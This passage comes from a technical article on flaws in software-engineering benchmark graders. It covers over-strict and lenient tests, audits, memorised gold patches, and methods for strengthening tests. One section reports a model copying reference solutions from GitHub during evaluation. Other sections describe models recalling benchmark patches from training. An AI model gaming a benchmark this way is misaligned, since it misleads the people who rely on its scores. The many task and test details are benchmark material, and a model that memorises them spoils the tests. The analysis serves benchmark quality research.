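The prompt specifies one leading space, but the tests require two, so a candidate that follows the prompt exactly will fail. Any candidate that passes must have departed from the prompt, perhaps because its author looked at existing code in the project or remembered the accepted patch.

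Mismatches like the one in sympy-18199 occur elsewhere in SWE-bench Verified, the filtered set of 500 tasks. *PAIChecker* (2026) reports 68 tasks, or 13.6 percent, in which the pull request doesn't match the issue. In 12 of them, the pull request resolves several issues but the task states only one. The 68 also include 14 accepted patches that introduced new bugs and 16 that were incomplete, so the project had to follow up on them later. Acceptance by the maintainers is good evidence that a patch is useful, but the patch may still be an incomplete or incorrect answer to the issue.

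### Screening the tasks by hand

When OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified in 2024, 93 developers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. They rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague its statement was and on how likely its fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. Three people rated each task and the most severe rating counted, so one person's objection was enough to remove a task. Reviewers flagged 61.1 percent of the tasks for their tests and 38.3 percent for their statements, and the screening removed 68.3 percent in all.

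In scikit-learn-14520, one of the rejected tasks, a user noticed that a parameter called `copy` had no effect but wasn't sure if this was a bug. During the review of the pull request, the developers decided to keep the parameter and warn people that it would be removed. The test requires that warning, with the exact wording from their discussion. A solver who made `copy` work would fail, and so would one who guessed that a warning was needed but worded it differently.

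This strict screening probably removed many fair tasks, which OpenAI accepted in exchange for a cleaner set. Even so, pylint-4551 and sympy-18199 got through. Reviewers have trouble spotting an overly strict test just by reading it next to the gold patch, because they have to imagine a different fix that nobody has written.

### Rates for failed tasks and for whole benchmarks

OpenAI's February 2026 audit covered 138 Verified tasks that o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. Of the 138 tasks, 59.4 percent had faults. Specifically, 35.5 percent of the 138 had tests that enforced particular implementation details, 18.8 percent had tests for features that the statement didn't mention, and 5.1 percent had other faults.

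The 59.4 percent figure covers only tasks that OpenAI chose because a strong model kept failing them, though people sometimes quote it for the whole benchmark. Unfair tests can cause such failures, so they are probably more common in these tasks than in the rest. The figure amounts to 82 faulty tasks. If none of the other 362 tasks had a fault, the rate for all of Verified would be 16.4 percent, and any faults among them would raise it.

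Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, estimated what share of tasks in the whole benchmark had over-specified tests. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's statement and tests, but not its gold patch. Each model had to imagine competent developers who knew the project and had read the statement, and decide whether every correct fix they might write would pass. A task counted as over-specified only if both models thought some correct fix would fail.

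The first trial covered 206 tasks that earlier audits and results had labelled. Together, the two models flagged 89 percent of the over-specified tasks and 4 percent of the fair ones, while GPT-6.1 Sol alone flagged 18 percent of the fair ones. On the full benchmarks, the pair flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23 percent) and 258 of the 731 public Pro tasks (35 percent). All the judging, including the trial runs, cost $94.

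The share of tasks flagged as over-specified also depends heavily on which tasks are sampled. It was 85 percent among Verified tasks that none of the top 30 public submissions had solved, and 5 percent among those that at least 90 percent of the submissions had solved.

The labelled tasks were clear cases, so the judges may do worse on borderline ones. All the fair tasks came from Verified, so the rate of false flags on Pro is unknown.

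### Regrading patches that had failed

A flag means that some correct fix would fail, but it doesn't show that any model wrote one. Aggarwal and Hu therefore went through the top 30 submissions and collected 2,186 patches that had failed the fail-to-pass tests of flagged tasks without breaking anything else. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen only the requirements that the issue didn't specify. A loosened test suite counted as valid if the unfixed code still failed it, the gold patch passed, and patches that had solved the task before still passed. Under the loosened tests, 61 percent of the failed patches passed.

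Loosening any test will let more patches pass, even if the test was fair. To measure this effect, Aggarwal and Hu also forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29 percent of the patches that had failed those tasks then passed. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. When the model was allowed to leave the tests of unflagged tasks unchanged, it always did.

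In django-16667, a date field on a web form crashes if someone submits an enormous year. The issue doesn't say what the field should return instead, but the test requires the string `0-0-0`. A patch that returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

In pylint-4661, a user wants pylint to stop storing data in its own folder and follow a standard that would put the data in `~/.local/share/pylint`. The gold patch uses the system's cache folder instead, and the test checks for that folder. None of the top 30 submissions passed this test. All 30 passed a loosened version, including one that used the exact folder named in the issue. But the loosened test accepts almost any absolute path containing "pylint", so a patch that stored the data in `/tmp/pylint` would also pass.

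Therefore, at most 61 percent of these patches were correct. If the full 61 percent were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks, and 28 of the 30 would change rank.

### Written requirements in SWE-Bench Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, tried to prevent false rejections by giving the solver more information. They took pairs of consecutive commits, which are saved versions of a project, and separated the changes to test files from the gold patch. Because commit messages are often incomplete, people rewrote the available information as a problem statement and added a list of requirements based on the tests and the gold patch. Where the tests call new classes or functions, an interface section gives their names. With such a section, the solver of pylint-4551 would have known to write `get_annotation`.

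The requirements should describe what the code must do without saying how to do it. They often omit something that the tests check, or reveal too much of the solution.

In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious, based on the prompts, the tests and the models' attempts. Two separate reviews then examined the flagged tasks. In one, language-model agents investigated each task inside its project and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the 731. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. The estimate of about 30 percent that led OpenAI to withdraw its recommendation summarises these two results. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they couldn't find faults that the filter had missed.

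By then, the best models' pass rate on the 731 tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. The model with the higher rate passed about 587 tasks. The agents found only 531 tasks free of faults, so it must have passed at least 56 that they judged broken. By the engineers' count, it passed at least 105 broken tasks. Some of those tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete patch could pass. On others, the model must have supplied a detail that the prompt didn't give.

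The audits disagree about how common lenient tests are. OpenAI's engineers chose them as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the 731 tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1 percent. In a separate check of 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks, lenient tests were the most common fault. In one task, users of the forum software NodeBB should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an address.

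The same check turned up requirements that describe the gold patch in far more detail than the tests need. These requirements reveal part of the answer, and a solver who follows them will write something close to the gold patch whether or not that is the best design.

It also found a task with incorrect tests. Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, once had a bug that made its "is not one of" operator behave like "is one of". Given the value 3 and the list 5, 3.14159 and 4, the operator should return true, but the tests from that version pass only if it returns false. Flipt's developers later fixed the bug, but the benchmark kept the old tests, so a correct operator fails them.

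| Audit | Tasks covered | How the tasks were chosen | Share with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2024 | 1,699 from SWE-bench | At random | 61.1% (tests may reject valid solutions) |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 from Verified | o3 often failed them | 59.4% (tests or statement) |
| Aggarwal and Hu | 500 from Verified | Whole benchmark | 23% (over-specified tests) |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | 731 from Pro | Whole public set, with review of 286 | 27.4% or 34.1% (any serious fault) |
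| Aggarwal and Hu | 731 from Pro | Whole public set | 35% (over-specified tests) |

### What a model gains by remembering the patch

Over-specified tests don't lower every model's score equally, which makes them a bigger problem. SWE-bench's projects are public, so a model may have seen the accepted patch, or a description of it, during training.

The tests of django-14725 require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task statement doesn't explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had a parameter of this name, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and decided to implement it because hidden tests would check the new behaviour. An equally able model that had not been trained on Django's release notes could have written the same feature under another name and failed the tests. OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved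 31 tasks, including this one, that the company had considered almost impossible.

A simple model shows how large the advantage could be. Let *s* be the chance that a model writes a patch that satisfies the task statement, and *f* the share of tasks whose tests also demand an unstated detail. Let *g* be the chance that a correct patch has this detail anyway, and *m* the chance that the model remembers it when it would otherwise have chosen differently. If the tests make no other errors, the expected score is

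$$s\,\big[(1-f) + f\,\big(g + (1-g)\,m\big)\big]$$

Suppose *s* is 0.9, *f* is 0.23 and *g* is one third. A model that remembers nothing scores 76 percent, and an equally able model that remembers the missing detail half the time (*m* = 0.5) scores 83 percent. For comparison, the best score on Verified rose by six points, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent, in the six months before OpenAI's February audit. The values of *g* and *m* are guesses, and remembering a patch would also raise *s*. Still, a gap of this size between two models needn't reflect any difference in skill.

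There is good evidence that models remember these tasks. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every Verified task, for up to 15 turns each, and all three reproduced the gold patch or exact details of the task statement for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the identifier of one Django task, wrote out the corrected pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, estimated how common this is. They revealed each issue piece by piece to a model that had no access to the project, and human experts judged whether its answers contained anything it hadn't been told. For every model tested, more than 65 percent of Verified tasks showed clear signs of leakage, and the model recalled part of the patch or the tests on more than 18 percent.

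They then disguised the projects by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions, and reordering and rewriting code without changing what it did. This lowered scores on Verified by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. It had no such effect on tasks created after the models' release, so the disguise itself doesn't seem to make the work harder. But the higher scores on the undisguised projects could come from memory of particular patches or from general familiarity with well-known projects, which also helps human programmers.

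A common check for memorisation is to compare passing patches with the gold patch. *SWE Atlas* (2026) does this for its own tasks and finds no cluster of near-identical solutions. The comparison can reveal that a model copied a whole patch, but it would miss a case like `edit_only`, where one remembered name is enough to pass and the rest of the code can be new.

AI companies have begun to mention the problem alongside their scores. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) points to a note on memorisation next to the Pro score in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement, and to a similar footnote in Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.7. He also complains that OpenAI published its audit findings without saying which tasks were faulty. Without that information, nobody else can recalculate a model's score using only the sound tasks.

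With labels for each task, a builder could compare how far each model's pass rate falls on over-specified tasks. If two models do equally well on fair tasks and one does much better on over-specified ones, memory is a likely reason, though skill at working out a project's conventions could also explain the difference. Aggarwal and Hu suggest asking models for the unstated details with and without access to the project. A detail that a model can supply without seeing the project probably comes from training.

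Solvers with internet access can look up the reference solution instead of remembering it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

### Changing the statement or the tests

Dan and colleagues repaired the public Pro tasks under one main rule. If the gold patch adds a behaviour and a hidden test checks it, the task statement has to describe the behaviour, but not how the gold patch achieves it. In a task from vuls, a security scanner, two models reported an application as `Sample.app`, which was consistent with the instructions, but the test expected `Sample`. The repaired statement says to remove the `.app` ending.

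This works for names, messages and values that a test can reasonably demand. It doesn't work if the test checks how the gold patch happens to be written, because stating that would give the solution away. Dan and colleagues discarded such tasks and refused to change a correct statement to match a wrong test.

A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, checked each repaired statement by writing a solution from it. The repair was kept only if that solution passed the hidden tests. The review took 23 engineers 404 hours.

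They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642 of the original 731. The 480 affected tasks make up 66 percent of Pro, but that is not the share that was unfair to correct patches. About half of them had faults in the grading scripts or the environment, some of them small. In 141 tasks the main fault was an unstated requirement, and in another 15 it was a contradiction between the statement and the tests. Together these two groups make up 21 percent of the benchmark.

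The effect on scores was still large. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a version of the small open model Qwen3.5-9B that solves 39.6 percent of the tasks in the original Pro and 70.2 percent in V2. Even if the model had failed all 89 discarded tasks, removing them would have raised its score only to about 45 percent, so most of the rise must have come from clearer task statements and better grading. Claude Opus 5, the strongest system that Dan and colleagues tested, now solves 99.4 percent, so a repaired benchmark may be too easy to compare the best models.

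*Arctic-SWE* found the same mismatch in training data. Out of 17,861 tasks, 1,233 had tests that checked for something the issue never mentioned, and many more had tests that a wrong patch could pass. During training, a correct patch that misses an unstated requirement earns no reward, so the model is rewarded for guessing what the original author did. *Arctic-SWE* used a language model to rewrite those 1,233 issues so that they state what the tests check, and left the tests unchanged.

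For a builder with a single faulty task, it can be right to change either the statement or the tests. In pylint-4551, the statement could give the name `get_annotation`, but it would be better for the tests to run pyreverse and check the diagram, which is all the user cared about. In sympy-18199, the builder can add the two missing issues to the statement, which keeps the original amount of work, or remove their tests, which makes the task easier.

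Whichever option the builder chooses, at least one person who hasn't seen the gold patch should then solve the task, though one success doesn't show that the tests accept every correct patch.

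## Adding tests to catch wrong patches

The tests that come with an accepted patch can also be too lenient. In one SWE-bench task, the plotting library seaborn has to fit a curve to data with missing values, and the original test uses data with missing values in both *x* and *y*. One agent's patch removes the missing values from *x* and *y* separately, then raises an error if their lengths differ. It passes the test but fails when only *x* has a missing value.

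Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, had a language model write extra tests for such tasks and looked for patches that behaved differently from the gold patch. Two of the researchers reviewed every difference. They concluded that 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified had too few tests, and that 92 of the 584 patches that had passed those tasks' original tests were wrong.

Adding tests can only make a grader stricter because, as Wu and colleagues point out, any patch that passes the larger suite also passes the original one. Scores fall or stay the same whether or not the new tests are fair, so a lower score is no evidence that the tests have improved. If the expected results come from the gold patch, the new tests can also bring back false rejections that people had worked to remove.

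### Running the tests that already exist

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the accepted pull request changed, so a patch can break another part of the project and still pass. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran each project's full test suite on 877 passing patches. The patches came from three leading agents of the time, which solved between 53 and 62 percent of SWE-bench Verified. Sixty-eight patches (7.8 percent) failed tests that the gold patch passed. One of them changed how Django encodes session data in an older format and failed a test of the existing decoder for that format.

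These tests are fairly safe to add because most of them are unrelated to the gold patch, but they still need some sorting. Wang and colleagues ignored failures on a few that checked only coding style, such as spaces at the end of a line. They also ran the relevant tests 20 times with the gold patch to find any that gave inconsistent results.

The grader also has to read the test results correctly. Yu, Zhu and colleagues found that SWE-bench's software for reading test logs misread tests whose log entries ran over two lines. In one Django task, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Correcting this software exposed 79 patches on Verified that SWE-bench had wrongly recorded as passing.

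### How PatchDiff finds a difference

A full test suite still misses faults that no developer thought to test. To look for these, Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, which applies differential testing to a candidate and the gold patch:

1. PatchDiff runs the project's tests under each patch and records the calls that lead from a test to a function that either patch changed. The first function outside the test code becomes a target. PatchDiff keeps up to ten targets, starting with those closest to the changed code.
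2. For each target, a small language model, GPT-4o mini, receives both patches and the surrounding code. It writes ten test files that should pass under one patch and fail under the other.
3. If a file doesn't separate the patches and some of its tests fail under both, the model gets up to two chances to repair them so that they pass with the gold patch.
4. PatchDiff runs each remaining test 20 times under each patch. It keeps the test if it passes all 20 runs under one patch and fails at least once under the other.

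The last rule removes very unstable tests but can let through slightly unstable ones. Suppose that a test fails at random in 1 percent of runs, whichever patch is in place. The chance that it passes all 20 runs under one patch and fails at least once under the other is

$$2 \times 0.99^{20} \times (1 - 0.99^{20}) \approx 0.30$$

Requiring the test to fail all 20 runs under the second patch would almost eliminate this risk, but it would also discard tests for faults that appear only sometimes.

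PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6 percent). The full test suites had caught only 45 of those 260. Agents have improved a lot since then, so the rates may be different for current patches.

### What the 51 undecided patches mean

A patch can differ from the gold patch and still be correct, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 differing patches by hand. One author compared each patch with the issue, the project, the test results and the gold patch, and discussed unclear cases with a second author.

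| Verdict | Patches | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 11 | Broke something that had worked before |
| Wrong | 6 | Fixed only part of the issue |
| Wrong | 3 | Made an unrelated change to the program's behaviour |
| Wrong | 2 | Contained a plain coding mistake |
| Right | 2 | The gold patch had made an unrelated change |
| Right | 2 | The test used an invalid input |
| Undecided | 51 | Neither the issue nor the project settled the required behaviour |

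One of the wrong patches concerns `Point2D`, which creates a point in SymPy. SymPy doesn't allow imaginary coordinates. A user found that, with automatic evaluation turned off, it also rejected the ordinary point (1, 2). The cause was `im(a)`, which should give the imaginary part of a coordinate. With evaluation off, Python treated its result as true for every coordinate. Leaving aside a check that each coordinate is a number, the two patches raise the error under these conditions:

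```python
any(im(a).is_zero is False for a in coords)   # gold patch
evaluate and any(im(a) for a in coords)       # candidate
```

The candidate skips the check when evaluation is off. PatchDiff's test tries to create `Point2D(I, 1, evaluate=False)`, where `I` is the imaginary unit. The gold patch raises the error, and the candidate creates an invalid point. The issue doesn't mention this input, but SymPy already prohibited imaginary coordinates, and nothing in the issue suggested allowing them. A reviewer can therefore call the candidate wrong without relying on the gold patch.

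For the undecided patches, the reviewers could find no such rule. In one task from the plotting library Matplotlib, users couldn't save certain figures to a file because each figure was linked to a canvas, the object that draws it on the screen. The candidate patch removes the link when saving the figure and does not restore it after loading. The gold patch looks up the canvas whenever the program needs it, so the canvas is available after loading. The issue only asks for saving to work. A test that uses the canvas after loading would fail the candidate, but only the gold patch's behavior would support that verdict.

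The 51 undecided cases make it hard to say how many passing patches were wrong. If the sample is typical, the share of the 877 patches that were wrong is between about 11 percent, if all 51 are right, and about 31 percent, if all 51 are wrong. Both figures include patches that only the full test suites caught. A grader that fails every patch that behaves differently from the gold patch counts all 51 as wrong.

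### SWE-ABS: writing wrong patches to improve the tests

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to strengthen the tests for all 500 Verified tasks. In the first stage, the model is given the issue, the gold patch and the original tests, and writes new tests for unusual cases. SWE-ABS then finds nearby lines of code that affect the changed lines or depend on them. If the new tests don't run some of these lines, the model writes more tests.

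In the second stage, the model writes mutants. Each mutant is a patch that looks like a reasonable fix and passes the original tests but gets something wrong, rather than a small mechanical change. In a task from the astronomy library Astropy, a file reader has to accept the word `NO`, which marks missing data, in any mix of capital and small letters. One mutant accepts `NO` and `no` but not `No`. If the current tests miss a mutant, the model adds a test that the gold patch passes and the mutant fails.

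Some mutants behave exactly like the gold patch, so SWE-ABS has three models judge each one and takes the majority verdict. These verdicts matched human labels for 98 of 100 sampled mutants. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) also designs mutants to expose weaknesses in existing tests, but it works on short Python problems and can use the larger HumanEval+ and MBPP+ test suites to decide which mutants are faulty. Few real projects have a second, much stronger test suite.

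Yu, Cao and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard, and 2,184 of them (19.78 percent) failed. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, which moved it to fifth place, and the second-place agent moved up to first.

| Tests added to Verified | Tasks on which a passing patch now fails | Average drop in score (points) |
|---|---|---|
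| UTBoost | 10 | 0.7 |
| SWE-ABS, first tests only | 190 | 10.3 |
| SWE-ABS, with tests for missed lines | 198 | 11.3 |
| SWE-ABS, with mutants as well | 251 | 14.6 |

Most of the effect came from the first tests, and the mutants contributed much more than the search for missed lines. The whole process cost about $2.50 per task.

### New tests that copied the gold patch

SWE-ABS has two safeguards against over-specified tests. In the first, the model reviews its own tests for exact error messages, unnecessary ordering and other details of the gold patch. In another Astropy task, it had written a test that required the gold patch's exact error message for a table with the wrong first column. It replaced this with checks that the message contained both column names and the phrases "expected", "found" and "first column". These checks are less strict, but they would still reject a message such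 as "the table must begin with 'time', not 'flux'".

The second safeguard uses the mutants that the three models judged to behave like the gold patch. If a test rejects one of these, the model loosens the test. But such mutants may be poor substitutes for independent solutions, because the model writes them by altering the gold patch. In the paper's example, the mutant differs only by a missing comment, so it will pass any test that the gold patch passes, even an unfair one.

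Before reporting their main results, Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 with new tests that still depended on the gold patch's behaviour. One task was to fix a crash in pytest, a testing tool, when it displayed certain binary data. The gold patch displays the data safely and happens to limit the text to 42 characters. The new tests enforced this limit, although the issue requires only that pytest not crash and the function's default limit is 240 characters.

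The team corrected or removed the faulty tests for these 53 tasks. Afterwards, the new tests still rejected at least one passing patch on 45 of the 53 (85 percent), compared with 206 of the other 447 tasks (46 percent). Excluding the 53 tasks would reduce the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683. Some of the corrected tests may still be too strict, though these tasks may also be easier to get wrong.

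The paper calls 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6 percent. Wu and colleagues note that this is a share of tasks, not the share of valid patches that the tests reject. That second share remains unknown.

The check of the rejected patches doesn't supply it either. Two authors independently sorted 100 of the 2,184 patches by type of error and resolved their disagreements. They attributed 47 to faulty logic, 35 to incomplete fixes and the rest to smaller categories such as wrong data types. In slides for a 2026 conference, Yu and colleagues give slightly different figures, 46 and 29, and report an agreement score of 0.67, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But every named category was a kind of error, with none for patches that were valid or impossible to decide, the label Wang and colleagues gave to two thirds of their sample.

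Some of the rejections are clearly right. In one Django task, the "Save as new" button should appear for users who have permission to add records. An agent's patch also required permission to change existing records, so some of these users would not have seen the button.

The paper's leading example is less clear. Django has to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can hold only text. The gold patch converts the password with `str()`, but 25 agents' patches don't, and they fail a new test that uses an integer as the password. The patches are wrong if the precondition allows integer passwords in Django's settings, but if it requires text, the test uses an invalid input.

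### SWEPatchTest: judging tests by many patches

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, measure both kinds of error in tests that agents write. Their benchmark has 619 tasks, with an average of 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches for each. To succeed on a task, an agent's tests must:

- fail on the original code and pass with the gold patch;
- accept every correct patch;
- reject every incorrect patch.

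The best agent, which uses GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded on only 9.2 percent of the tasks. It met the first condition on 59.3 percent, so checking its tests against only the gold patch would have made them look far better.

| Model | Meets first condition | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Meets all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
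| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

GPT-5.6-sol's tests rejected more incorrect patches than any other agent's, but they accepted only about half of the correct ones. Over-specified tests are only part of the reason, because the benchmark also gives no credit for runs that crash or time out. Tests that fail even with the gold patch will probably fail with other correct patches too. When tests must judge every patch correctly, a single mistake among more than a hundred patches is enough to fail a task. The small differences between the top three models in the last column could be due to chance.

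The labels are another limitation, because Lu and colleagues count a patch as correct if it passes the source benchmark's own tests. More than half of the tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI no longer recommends. The team tried to remove tasks with weak or over-specified tests, first with a language model and then with a manual review, which left 461 of Pro's 731 tasks. A further filter then removed the easiest tasks.

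A task from the web server Caddy shows why the labels still matter. The server failed to start if its `default_bind` setting listed several addresses. An agent's tests for this issue didn't check the order of the addresses, which the official tests do, so they accepted a patch labelled incorrect. They also required an error if the setting was empty, so they rejected a patch labelled correct. The issue doesn't specify either behaviour. The agent's test for an empty setting is over-specified, but the official test of the order may be too, in which case the patch labelled incorrect may be valid.

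### Trying new tests on valid alternatives

Before adding a test to a grader, the builder should run it on several valid solutions that differ from the gold patch. One or two are not enough. If a test wrongly rejects a fraction *f* of valid solutions, the chance that at least one of *k* independent solutions will reveal this is

$$1 - (1-f)^k$$

If a test rejects one in five valid solutions, checking it against one alternative valid solution reveals the problem 20 percent of the time. With five alternatives the chance rises to 67 percent, and with 14 it rises to 96 percent.

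Patches that passed the original tests are a convenient source of alternatives, and popular benchmarks have thousands of them. But some are wrong, so a person has to examine any that the new test rejects. They also exclude every valid solution that the original tests rejected, so if the old and new tests both require the same function name, these patches won't reveal that requirement. At least some of the alternatives should come from people or models that haven't seen the gold patch or the tests.

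*EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in engineering software, follows a similar procedure. The task authors label alternative and defective submissions before running the grader, and a second person reviews the labels. In the reported check, the graders accepted all 85 alternative solutions and rejected all the defective submissions. However, the defective submissions were either empty or reports with no design, so the check doesn't show whether the graders would catch a plausible mistake. Mutants like those in SWE-ABS would be a harder test.

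Examining the patches that tests reject is also important. The annotators for *MLOps-Bench* (2026) reviewed ten agent patches that differed from the reference and judged all ten correct. This is good evidence that the tests can accept different solutions, but it can't show how many valid ones they reject. METR (2026) had project maintainers review 31 patches for 27 Verified issues and found only one issue on which the original tests had rejected valid patches. With so few issues, the true share of such issues could be as high as 19 percent.

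Maintainers are well placed to judge such patches because they may know what they wanted even if the issue doesn't specify it. If they confirm that the new test checks something they need, the builder should add that requirement to the task statement and have the agents retry it. If nobody can justify the requirement without pointing to the gold patch, the builder should drop the test.

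## Without a reference: tests, properties and proofs from the specification

A builder who has a task statement but no trusted program can still grade candidates. Writing a handful of tests by hand takes the least work, and requiring a mathematical proof that the candidate is right on every allowed input takes the most. Either way, someone first has to turn the task statement into something a computer can check, and a mistake in that translation can make the verdict wrong.

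### One test for each rule

The builder can start by breaking the task statement into rules short enough to test one at a time. Suppose a function has to split a sum of money, in whole cents, as evenly as possible among *n* people, with stated rules for who gets the extra cents and which inputs are errors.

| Rule | Test |
|---|---|
| The shares add up to the total | `sum(split(100, 3)) == 100` |
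| No two shares differ by more than a cent | `max(s) - min(s) <= 1`, where `s = split(100, 3)` |
| The first people get the extra cents | `split(101, 3) == [34, 34, 33]` |
| Fewer than one person is an error | `split(10, 0)` raises an exception |
| A negative total is an error | `split(-5, 2)` raises an exception |

Each test checks one rule, so if the statement didn't say who gets the extra cents, the builder could delete the third test and the others would still be fair.

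The task comes from *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, a July 2026 study of tests that language models write. For eight small tasks like this one, two Claude models wrote 48 programs from short, informal tickets. Thirty of the programs failed a hidden test suite that the researchers had written by hand. One of them returned an empty list when *n* was zero, which only the fourth test in the table would catch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests for each task without seeing the programs. The researchers varied the instructions:

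| What the tester had besides the ticket | Faulty programs caught, of 30 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| A request to plan the cases first | 2 |
| Permission to write twice as many tests | 3 |
| A reminder to test invalid and extreme inputs | 18 |
| The full specification as a paragraph | 27 |
| The specification as a list of rules, with one test for each | 30 |

Most of the gain came from the specification's content, and only a little from splitting it into a list. But the specification contained rules that the ticket did not. The researchers had chosen tickets that left out how to treat unusual inputs, and the models that wrote the programs saw only the tickets. For example, the specification for a function that limits a number to a range required an error if the lower limit is above the upper one. If a benchmark tested this rule without giving it to the solver, the test would be over-specified.

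The advantage was also less stable than it appears in the table. When the researchers repeated the comparison on the same programs through a different service, Sonnet 4.6, again the tester, caught all 30 with the reminder alone.

The advantage disappeared on HumanEval+. The researchers took the rules from the published docstrings, so the list added little that the tester didn't already know. Tests written from the rules caught 13 of the 22 faulty programs, and tests written with only the reminder caught 14. Most of these faults were ordinary logic errors, which one test per rule can easily miss. Both kinds of test also rejected 38 of the 202 correct programs (19 percent) that Claude models had written. A grader with that many false rejections would be useless, so a person should check the expected results before using such tests.

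If a rule is missing, the grader can miss programs that break it. When the researchers deleted the rules about invalid input, the number of faulty programs caught fell from 30 to 6. Asking a model to supply the missing rules didn't solve the problem. Tests based on rules that Sonnet 4.6 derived from the ticket caught only 47 percent of the faulty programs. When the researchers prompted it to concentrate on errors and limits, the tests caught all of them but also rejected a third of the correct programs. One invented rule required a function that reads Roman numerals to reject lowercase "iv". A model can draft most of the rules, but someone who knows the intended behaviour has to decide the unusual cases.

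Even when the list of rules is complete, each rule is tested with only one input. For a function that cuts a list into pieces of a given size, one rule required an error for any size below 1. The tester tried 0, which the faulty programs correctly rejected, and so missed that they accepted −1.

### Properties on random inputs

A property is a statement that must hold for every allowed input, so a program can generate inputs at random and nobody has to work out the expected outputs. Tools such as QuickCheck for Haskell and Hypothesis for Python do this, and when an input fails, they look for a simpler one that also fails.

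For a sorting function, the obvious property is that the output is in ascending order. This function satisfies it:

```python
def sort(xs): return []
```

An empty list has no items out of order, so no number of random inputs will expose the fault. The property says nothing about how the output relates to the input. The builder can add that the output must contain exactly the input's elements, each the same number of times:

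```python
from collections import Counter

def holds(sort, xs):
    out = sort(list(xs))               # the candidate gets its own copy
    in_order = all(a <= b for a, b in zip(out, out[1:]))
    same_items = Counter(out) == Counter(xs)
    return in_order and same_items
```

`Counter` records how often each element occurs. If the builder compared sets instead, a candidate that dropped repeated elements would pass. Without the copy, a candidate could empty the input list and return it, and the two empty lists would match.

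For lists of integers, these two properties allow exactly one output per input, so together they are as strict as a correct reference. A complete set of properties like this amounts to a checker. For many tasks, though, the property needed to complete the set is hard to test. In the shortest-path task, checking that no shorter path exists requires searching the graph, which is most of the original task.

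Random inputs can still miss rare cases, but the builder can make those cases more common. Lists of ten random numbers between one and a million hardly ever contain a repeat, so a candidate that drops repeats will probably go undetected. If the numbers lie between 0 and 9, almost every list will contain a repeat and expose the error.

Someone has to write the properties and the generator, and a model that writes them may invent requirements. In the July 2026 study, properties that a model wrote from the tickets caught 28 of the 30 faulty programs. But 2 of the 15 sets of properties rejected the researchers' correct program because they required an error for the Roman numeral "IIII". The specification ruled out invalid characters but not unusual combinations of valid ones.

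### Metamorphic relations

Sometimes the correct output is unknown or hard to check, but it is clear how the output should change when the input changes. A metamorphic relation is a rule that describes this change. The grader runs the candidate on two related inputs and compares the two outputs.

Take the shortest-path task, and suppose that every link works in both directions. The shortest path from A to D must then have as many links as the shortest path from D to A:

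```python
len(path(graph, "A", "D")) == len(path(graph, "D", "A"))
```

Running the test doesn't require knowing the right length. It compares only the lengths because a correct program may return `[A, B, D]` one way and `[D, C, A]` the other. If links could work in one direction only, the two lengths could differ, and the test would then reject correct programs.

A program that returns the *longest* path that visits no node twice satisfies the relation on every graph, and its paths start and end at the right nodes and use only links in the graph. In the test graph, A links to B and C, which both link to D. From A to B the program returns `[A, C, D, B]` instead of `[A, B]`, and from B to A it returns a path of the same length.

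A second relation catches this program. If the grader adds a direct link between A and D, the shortest path between them must become `[A, D]`, but the longest path still has two links. However, a program that returns the direct link when there is one, and the longest path otherwise, satisfies both relations.

A metamorphic relation misses any fault that changes both outputs consistently. The builder has to know the subject well enough to find several true relations that different faults would break.

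### Using mutants to find missing properties

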